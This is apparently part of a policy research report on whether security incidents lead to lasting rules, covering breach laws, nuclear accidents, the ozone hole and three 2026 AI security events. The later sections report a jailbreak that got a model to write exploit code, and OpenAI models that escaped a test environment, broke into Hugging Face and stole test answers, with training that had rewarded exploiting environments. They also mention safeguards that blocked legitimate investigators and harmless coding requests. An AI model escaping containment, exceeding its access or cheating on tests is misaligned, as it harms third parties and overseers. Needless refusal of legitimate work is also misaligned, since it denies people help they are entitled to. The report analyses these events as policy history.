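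The three events were the attacks of 11 September, Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance, and the 2018 scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. All three measures rose after a focusing event, especially the number of organisations. Overall, the debate narrowed again over the following years, as Downs would expect. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had no statistically significant effect when Antoine tested it separately, perhaps because the data ended in 2019.

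Even with these increases, each policy received, on average, less than 0.08 percent of the world's news coverage in the database. The spread of national privacy laws had no significant effect on the debate, which suggests that technical bodies can remain fairly isolated from what legislatures do.

Antoine chose the three events partly because media worldwide had covered them, and left out smaller scandals such as the one over Google's Street View cars. The results therefore show what very prominent events can do, and may not apply to an ordinary breach. They also cover only the debate, which technology companies still dominated. Antoine did not test whether the standards themselves became stricter.

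### How breach-notification laws spread

Data-breach laws allow a better test because every American state eventually adopted one, but at different times. Researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet.

California passed the first data breach notification law in 2002, a few months after a hacker got into a payroll database with records on about 265,000 state employees. Since July 2003, businesses and state agencies have had to tell Californians when an unauthorised person has probably obtained certain unencrypted personal data about them. The law was meant to help people protect themselves and give organisations a reason to improve their security.

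In February 2005, California's breach notification law brought a much larger scandal to light. ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold personal information, had sold records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. The company first notified about 35,000 Californians, as the law required, then about 110,000 people elsewhere after other states protested. *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) describes the ChoicePoint breach as a turning point for state legislation.

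By the end of 2009, 45 states had a breach notification law, and the last of the 50 enacted theirs in 2018. Congress held at least four hearings in 2005, but repeated attempts to pass a general federal law failed. The ChoicePoint breach probably sped up the spread of state laws, though states often copy one another and some would surely have followed California anyway. The laws also spread more easily because states had a working text to copy and the main duty was to send letters, which costs far less than replacing equipment.

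Unusually, California's reporting law came before the ChoicePoint incident that made it popular. Without the law, ChoicePoint might never have told the public about the incident. A modest reporting duty can therefore help bring about later rules, even if it does little for security itself.

### Whether the laws reduced harm

Breach-notification laws could reduce harm in two ways. People who receive a warning can freeze their credit or close an account, and companies that fear having to send one may protect their data better. Buckman and colleagues express the second idea mathematically. Suppose a company spends an amount *e* on security, a breach would cost it *c*, and the chance of a breach is *p*(*e*), which falls as spending rises. Its expected total cost is:

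*p*(*e*) × *c* + *e*

The company should spend on security until one more dollar reduces expected losses by only one dollar, which happens when −*p*′(*e*) = 1/*c*. If a breach would cost $1 million, a $10,000 security measure is worth buying only if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than one percentage point. If the law raises the cost of a breach to $2 million, the same measure is worth buying if it lowers the chance by more than half a percentage point.

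*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used FTC complaints from 2002 to 2009 to compare states before and after they adopted a disclosure law. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Breaches caused at most 35 percent of known identity theft, so this would be about 2 percent of the total. A 2008 version of the paper, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect, as HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not So Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) reported.

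Later research left the question open. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) covers the adoption of laws in all 50 states and finds no decrease in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of data over the longer term. The paper calls these results "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data are good enough to rule out a large effect. Vaaler, one of the researchers behind that study, suggests several reasons in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (2023): incentives to invest in security are weak, companies struggle to tell which business partners protect data well, and some companies insure against the cost of breaches.

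Breach counts need particular caution. Romanosky and colleagues warned that a notification law forces companies to disclose breaches they would once have hidden, so the number on record rises even if security stays the same. The extra reports could hide a real improvement. This objection does less to weaken the finding about misuse of data.

Another possibility is that only some laws work. Kesari (2024) examined identity-theft reports since 2000 using synthetic control, which compares each state that adopts a law with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier figures followed a similar path. Laws that required companies to notify a state regulator reduced identity-theft reports by about 10 percent, according to the abstract, which the consumer group Public Citizen reproduced. Laws that required companies to tell consumers, or let consumers sue, had small effects. Some laws raised reports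 by about 4 percent.

Buckman and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 4,622 firms that had suffered a breach between 2005 and 2016 to see whether they suffered another. Requiring notice to the state attorney general made no significant difference, but giving consumers a right to sue reduced later breaches by up to 50 percent.

The 50 percent figure is very uncertain. It compares an estimated reduction of 0.054 breaches per firm per year with a baseline of 0.108, which is the model's estimate for a firm in a state with none of the five provisions studied. The average in the data was only 0.036, which is smaller than the estimated reduction. When the researchers allowed for a trend over time, the estimated reduction fell to 0.039. Their other tests also showed a reduction. The two studies also measured different things, since a company can suffer fewer breaches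 while criminals go on using data they stole elsewhere.

*What Work?*, Grindal's 2021 dissertation at Georgia Tech, studied four measures that go beyond notification: a Massachusetts data-security law, a federal law on health records, the FTC's case against the Wyndham hotel group, and New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies. It treated each as a quasi-experiment, which is somewhat like an experiment but without random assignment of companies to groups, and compared the trend in reported breaches before and after. The first three showed no effect. The New York rules were followed by about 27 fewer breaches in the next year.

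New York's rules differed from the other three in scope, content and penalties, any of which may explain their success. The result could also be chance. If none of the four had any effect, and each test had the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent success would still be roughly one in five.

A rule can last for decades without doing much to prevent the problem that prompted it. Breach notification easily meets the test for a lasting rule, since California's law has been in force for more than 20 years and every other state has one. But most estimates of its benefits are small, and the larger ones conflict on which provision matters.

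### Whether breached companies change their conduct

A company's own breach may not lead it to change if the law doesn't require it to, partly because investors forgive quickly. Romanosky and colleagues cite earlier research in which share prices fell by only 0.6 percent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and soon recovered.

Hilary and colleagues (2016), in a paper subtitled "Who Cares?", checked whether companies wrote more about cyber risk in their annual reports after a breach. They found no significant increase. Other researchers later repeated the test with a fuller list of search terms, comparing 279 annual reports from breached companies with 279 from similar companies without a breach. They found an increase, but only after severe breaches. The first result may therefore be due more to a poor measure than to managers' indifference.

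Annual reports show what companies tell investors, which may differ from what they do. The later researchers found some evidence that companies which expanded their disclosures were less likely to suffer another breach. Those companies might also have been improving their security, or might have been better run to begin with.

Buckman and colleagues give a more concrete example. After criminals stole payment-card data from Target in 2013, the retailer became one of the first American companies to adopt chip cards, which are much harder to copy. Here too, part of the change was already under way, as the card networks had announced well before the breach that shops without chip readers could be liable for certain kinds of fraud from October 2015. The theft probably made Target adopt sooner a technology that the whole industry was moving to.

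### Nuclear accidents and the ozone hole

People who expect a warning shot to produce international rules often point to nuclear power and the ozone layer. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators tightened requirements for training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body that December. No treaty followed, because the harm stayed in one country and the United States could fix most of the failures alone.

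In April 1986 the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions through the IAEA, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping countries respond to one. The agency already had technical staff and legal experts, and the Soviet Union was a member. Operators later created a worldwide inspection body modelled on the one set up in the United States after Three Mile Island, so that accident did have an international effect, but only after Chernobyl.

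The ozone hole over Antarctica, which scientists reported in May 1985, helped produce the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Scientists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. By the time they reported the hole, governments had been negotiating through the United Nations for years and had signed a general convention that March. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the gases, came to support international limits as substitutes became more promising.

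These cases suggest that an incident is more likely to lead to lasting rules when rivals trust an existing institution, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests align, and a remedy is ready. Stuxnet met few of these conditions, since its physical damage stayed in one country and no international body had authority over cyberattacks.

The list is plausible, but three cases are too few to test it. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so it is easy to find a combination that fits a few famous events. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan is a useful check because it received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led internationally to only a non-binding action plan. This may be because less harm crossed borders, or because the treaties that followed Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gaps, and one more case can't show which explanation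 is right.

### How strong the evidence is

The best data are on the effects of rules after they pass, though researchers using similar records disagree about those effects. There is much less evidence on what produces a rule. Antoine started from events but measured debate rather than rules, while Sivan-Sevilla started from policies and so could not count the incidents that led to none. None of these studies reliably estimates how often a serious incident leads to a binding rule, or to one that lasts.

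The best-supported finding is that existing institutions shape the response to an incident. Sivan-Sevilla found this in policy texts, Atkins and Lawson found it in interviews, and the history of Chernobyl suggests the same. Agreement between such different methods makes the finding somewhat more credible. But nearly all the cyber evidence is American, and it is easier to identify the institution that mattered once the outcome is known.

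A better study would choose its incidents before looking at what followed. Companies have reported hundreds of incidents to DHS's control-systems response team, and the public heard about few of them. Researchers with access to those records could, for example, draw a random sample, score each incident for harm and visibility, and check five years later whether any regulator had acted on it. They would also need to follow comparable industries with no incident over the same years.

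## Three AI security events of 2026 and the response

The three AI security events of 2026 in this section are too recent for anyone to have picked them for the rules they produced, though they aren't a random sample, because each made headlines. The documentation is recent and much of it is public, so it is easier than with Stuxnet to check whether an official or a document connects a measure to an event, or whether the measure merely came afterwards.

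### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not plan to release it to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

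Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers got a similar tool. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

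No attacker had used Mythos against anyone. The closest earlier case is the Aurora generator test of 2007. Both fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event only because it includes possible future harm. But software makers could confirm the flaws themselves, so officials did not have to take Anthropic's word for the danger.

### How the June order took shape

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the same month. The administration was already working on AI policy, and Mythos led it to move faster, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New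 Order* (2026). *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent still found the pace too slow and complained about a senior White House cyber official.

The best official evidence that Mythos prompted the order comes from Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser. On 6 May he told Fox Business that the White House was considering an order under which future models that could create similar vulnerabilities would have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) describes the proposal as a vetting system for models like Mythos.

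The idea of compulsory vetting was dropped within about two weeks. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order that made government review voluntary and explicitly ruled out licensing. The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, with some executives already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on worries that voluntary reviews could harden into a licensing system and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

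He signed a version on 2 June. It was largely the same as the draft, except that the maximum period of early government access had fallen from 90 days to 30, according to CSIS. Sacks's call may have led to that reduction, but not to the order's exclusion of licensing, which was already in the draft.

### What the order does

Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is about defending networks. The military and the agencies responsible for classified systems had 30 days to make cyber defence a priority. CISA also had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could confirm software flaws and coordinate fixes. Prosecutors were to prioritise cases against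 people who use AI to break into computers.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government test such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. This section of the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

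The order's text never mentions Mythos, although CSIS traces the order to it. Much of the content had other origins. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, note that a 2023 order by President Biden required frontier developers to share safety test results until the Trump administration rescinded it. The June order brought part of that back, but only for cyber abilities and for developers who agree.

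Mythos therefore probably explains why Trump signed an order in June and why it focused on hacking. It explains much less about the order's voluntary testing, which extended an existing arrangement. CSIS doubted that the order would change what developers do. The outcome fits Kingdon's theory, because voluntary testing was ready to expand, while licensing was still an idea that one official had raised on television.

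On 22 June, a body representing the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-enabled attacks on advanced systems could be months away. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* notes that the statement named no AI company, though recent discussion had centred on Anthropic's models.

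### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the government applied export controls to both. These controls can restrict use by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

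The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

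If that is right, the controls withheld an ability that anyone could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though others can check its claim about rival models. The company's relations with the administration were already bad. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used in surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. That history may have affected how the government interpreted Amazon's report.

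The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. This suggests he credited the new safeguards and did not think imposing the controls had been a mistake.

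Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily other people could discover it. Anthropic said such rules should become law for all frontier developers.

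Ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the government required an export licence for one company's product. This was legally consistent with the order, because the disclaimer covered only the order's section on AI models, and export controls rest on separate powers. TSA also used an existing power after the Colonial Pipeline attack, but its directives applied to every critical pipeline, whereas the export controls were in a letter about two models and lasted 18 days.

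Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned of something like this when the May signing fell through, saying that a White House without an orderly process would improvise under pressure and overreach. The June order called for a process but gave agencies until 1 August to design it, so it was not ready when Amazon's report arrived. The informal approach continued afterwards. OpenAI said the government had asked it to hold back the initial release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which it then made widely available on 9 July. Officials denied that they were running a de facto licensing system.

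The controls were a response to the Amazon report, so the April announcement contributed to them at most indirectly. Officials would probably have given less attention to a jailbreak of Fable if Mythos had not alarmed them first.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its internal network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible.

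Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nobody had told the models to do this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "a significant security incident", and the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

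The two companies were notably friendly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. He added that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that every defender should have broad access to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The investigation had given him a recent reason to want broad access. When his staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an openly available Chinese model instead.

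Neither company asked for regulation. This matters politically because victims who demand new rules are usually persuasive, but Hugging Face, the victim here, wanted fewer restrictions on the models that defenders use. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures.

OpenAI then began a review under its board's safety committee. The security company CrowdStrike helped establish what the models had done, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research were to assess their behaviour, according to OpenAI (2026). On 26 August the company published a technical report that was more damaging than its first statement. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen models in testing reach the open internet, and an alert in June had not stopped the test. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier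 signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The models had also got into other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The intrusion exposed a company's own policy failure. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation does not cover models that developers use internally. The Next Web adds that the EU's reporting rules might not cover the model that carried out most of the intrusion. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their AI systems, like OpenAI's, had gone rogue.

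### Officials respond to the intrusion

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was among the first in Congress to react. In a social media post, he called for regular independent safety tests, mandatory disclosure of security incidents, and international cooperation. Congress had not passed these demands into law by November, when Amodei was still asking it to require testing.

State officials went further in August, when 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details of the incident and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. The intrusion clearly caused both actions, so they are the firmest examples of an official response to it. An investigation can lead to a settlement with binding terms, but the letter and the subpoena only seek information.

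The link between the July intrusion and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is weaker. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began that summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. The inquiry's subject and timing fit the July intrusion, but also the jailbreak of Fable and the incidents other companies had admitted. The FTC was using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so the inquiry creates no new rule.

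White House officials were reviewing a proposal for an industry body to set standards for frontier AI. Its model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police themselves under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body in an essay, with voluntary membership until its tests proved reliable. Bloomberg had reported on the White House review before OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the intrusion, so the disclosure cannot have prompted the review. If such a body existed, a later incident could perhaps lead to its standards becoming mandatory, as NERC's did after the 2003 blackout.

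The EU's amendment to its AI Act took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. EU laws take far longer than that to pass, so the disclosure could not have prompted it. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. The summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Escapes Sandbox and Launches Cyberattack, Prompting EU Regulatory Response* nonetheless credits an AI system's escape with faster updates to the Act and stricter requirements for high-risk systems. An AI system wrote that summary, and it cites no EU document.

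### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The intrusion probably did not prompt the letter, which was about AI systems that help to build their successors and, with that many signatures, was probably in preparation before 21 July. But the intrusion may have brought it more readers and signatures.

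Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. He set out proposals for a law in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Several of these ideas would address what went wrong at OpenAI, particularly the evaluators, who might have pressed the company to act on the warnings in May and June. But this doesn't show that the incident led to the proposals.

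Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". He had accused Anthropic of much the same before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the incident does not seem to have changed his mind. He argues that leading companies want complicated rules that only they can afford to follow. This is a reasonable worry about compliance costs in general, since Anthropic already employs the kind of staff such rules would require. The argument is less convincing when applied to the waiting period, which would burden the leaders most because their models are much stronger. The charge is also politically convenient, because anyone who makes it can cite a company's willingness to be regulated as evidence against the regulation.

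British Prime Minister Andy Burnham used a speech on 30 November to ask countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter reported in December that he would rather settle international principles before bringing in a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Burnham said he was concerned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Crediting the compact to the intrusion by escaped models would be a guess, although such an intrusion is a natural example of losing control.

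A better case for the intrusion's influence is that it added to earlier alarms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the intrusion might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had shaken American policymakers. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the privacy specialist Simon MacDougall made a similar argument at a Dublin conference the month before the intrusion. He said that the biggest event is not always the one that produces new regulation, and that it matters how shocks combine. This explanation fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory, but it will also fit almost any AI law that passes in the next few years.

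### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused AI training for two weeks and introduced new safeguards. It would make more use of AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. This would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of some parts of training, a substantial expense for a company racing its competitors. Investigating the incident had probably cost another $4 million to $15 million in computing, according to experts quoted by Fortune (2026).

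Even so, OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. The company may not have wanted to appear to act only after an embarrassment. The safeguards may also have already been in development, since its staff had seen the problem in May. Either way, the intrusion seems to have sped up work that OpenAI says it would have done anyway.

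In tests described in OpenAI's technical report, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. An automatic review system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident. However, OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, and it did the second test with hindsight. The results suggest that the intrusion depended heavily on the test conditions, which is more reassuring for ChatGPT's users than for companies whose networks a future test could reach.

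On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and called for collective action on defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the letter followed several breaches involving advanced models, which had led some officials and technology leaders to renew their calls for curbs.

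The practice of restricting a model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted users began with Mythos in April and has become more common. Soon after Mythos, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities, to selected companies and agencies. On 1 September, OpenAI said that a newer model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level on its scale of cyber risk, and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Reuters reported that later that month OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief said had fallen short in alignment tests. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they also had commercial reasons to look careful.

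### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. According to Anthropic (2026), the companies reported them promptly to the US government and see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

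Outsiders therefore have little to check. But The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The ability itself was no surprise, because in July Anthropic had published attacks, found with Mythos Preview, on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic said then that neither attack affected any system in use.

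The remedy is a clear example of Kingdon's waiting solution, because governments had already prepared it for a different danger. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST has published standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which uses different mathematics. According to the joint statement, the newly discovered weaknesses do not affect these standards. Moving to them therefore protects against both threats.

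On 2 December, three days before the joint statement, the NSA urged owners, operators and suppliers of "national security systems" to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems are the government's most sensitive networks, including military and classified ones. The agency told them to list where they use vulnerable algorithms, adopt the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) connects the call to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that the NSA had been referring to their findings. Of the responses to the three events, this one has the best-documented link to its event.

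The reason for the advisory was easy to mistake at the time. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) described the advisory as following other Anthropic research from the same week, which had slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. That would have been a strange reason to adopt those standards faster. Three days later, the joint statement explained that the newly announced weaknesses, also discovered by Anthropic, were unrelated to that research.

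The two findings have somewhat conflicting implications. Anthropic said it knew of no practical way to break the newer standards but had become somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run. Organisations that switch to them quickly may therefore have to switch again. The NSA's advice allows for this by stressing that systems should make algorithms easy to replace. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing this kind of change, expects critical infrastructure operators with little money or staff to have the most difficulty.

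### Which deadlines moved

The NSA also gave reasons unrelated to AI. Foreign adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, and some equipment that agencies buy today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Adversaries can store the messages now and read them once a suitable quantum computer exists. Because of that risk, Trump signed an order on 22 June that brought the government's deadlines forward by four to five years (The Hacker News, 2026).

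| Who has to move | Deadline | When they set it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of new equipment for national security systems | 1 January 2027 | Before the December announcements |
| Federal agencies, for agreeing encryption keys on important systems | End of 2030 | 22 June 2026 (the earlier target was 2035) |
| Federal agencies, for digital signatures on important systems | End of 2031 | 22 June 2026 (the earlier target was 2035) |
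| Google, for its own systems | 2029 | Before the December announcements |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems | 5 December 2026 (the earlier plan was several years out) |

Only the two companies changed their own dates because of the findings. Outsiders can't completely rule out that officials already knew something in June, since the companies won't say when they made the discoveries. But worry about quantum computers, the reason stated in the June order, is enough to explain it.

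Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but advised most others to take a measured approach. The American agencies also said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Those reassurances may be accurate, but they make it easier for a company with a tight budget to wait.

Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They argue that their research gives defenders time, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's argument but also suggests that what they found may not stay secret.

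### The five questions

1. **Did attention rise?** Yes, after all three. Mythos worried bankers and security officials more than the public. The Hugging Face intrusion had a better story, but few ordinary people lost anything by it. After the cryptography announcement, Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit. It is too early to say whether attention to that will last beyond a few weeks.
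2. **Did officials act?** Trump signed the June order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. After the intrusion, state attorneys general demanded information, and the FTC may have had it partly in mind. On cryptography the NSA acted before the public knew which companies were involved.
3. **Did a binding rule follow?** Not one that covers AI developers generally. The June order called for directives that bind federal agencies, and the export controls briefly bound Anthropic. No binding rule can yet be traced to the intrusion. The compulsory deadlines for post-quantum cryptography were in place before anyone announced the findings.
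4. **Did practice change?** Software makers have found thousands of flaws with Mythos, although finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it. OpenAI says it now monitors its models more closely during training and testing, and outsiders will have to judge that by whether another model gets out. The first real test on cryptography will be whether both companies meet their 2027 deadlines.
5. **Did the rule last?** The export controls did not. For everything else it is too early. Five years from these events will be 2031, and the other test of a lasting rule, surviving a change of government, cannot come in the United States before January 2029 unless Trump leaves office early. The voluntary parts of the June order would not count even then.

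## Where AI incidents resemble Stuxnet and where they differ

Like Stuxnet, the three AI security events of 2026 have so far drawn a great deal of official attention but led to no general binding rule. But AI incidents differ from Stuxnet in ways that could help or hinder future rules, and one AI incident has already led to a ban. In 2026, after a January scandal over the chatbot Grok, the EU prohibited AI tools that make sexualised images of real people without their consent.

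### Causes and victims

After Stuxnet, new rules could bind only the potential victims, who objected to the cost. The company responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was American, identified itself within five days and later admitted missing earlier warnings. A legislature can impose duties directly on a company like that, which makes binding rules more likely than they were after Stuxnet.

This advantage is weaker when someone else misuses a model. The attackers who targeted Siemens controllers in August 2026 used AI-generated scripts, but officials can respond to such attacks by blaming the attackers and telling owners to secure their equipment. It is also hard to prove that an attack would have failed without AI.

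Another difference is that Stuxnet broke machines in Iran, while the July intrusion hit a company based in New York. Harm at home makes rules more likely, but only slightly, because ordinary people lost nothing. The Mythos and cryptography announcements were about harm that had not happened yet.

### Evidence

Analysts at rival companies had their own copies of Stuxnet and could correct one another. After an AI incident, the developer usually holds most of the evidence, including the model, the training records and the logs. Hugging Face could not tell whose AI had broken in, and the public learned of the missed warnings from OpenAI's own report.

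Legislators have to argue from evidence chosen by the companies they want to regulate, which makes rules less likely. But this problem is easier to fix than it was with Stuxnet, because no American court could order Iran to open its records, while Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI.

### Who would have to change

Securing control systems means changing equipment at thousands of sites, some of which can stop work only once every few years. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and they can change those models in weeks. Anthropic, for example, trained a new safeguard for Fable during the 18 days of export controls. A regulator could probably visit every frontier developer in a month, whereas CISA's draft reporting rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. Rules for AI developers are therefore more likely than rules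 for infrastructure owners were after Stuxnet, and would be easier to enforce.

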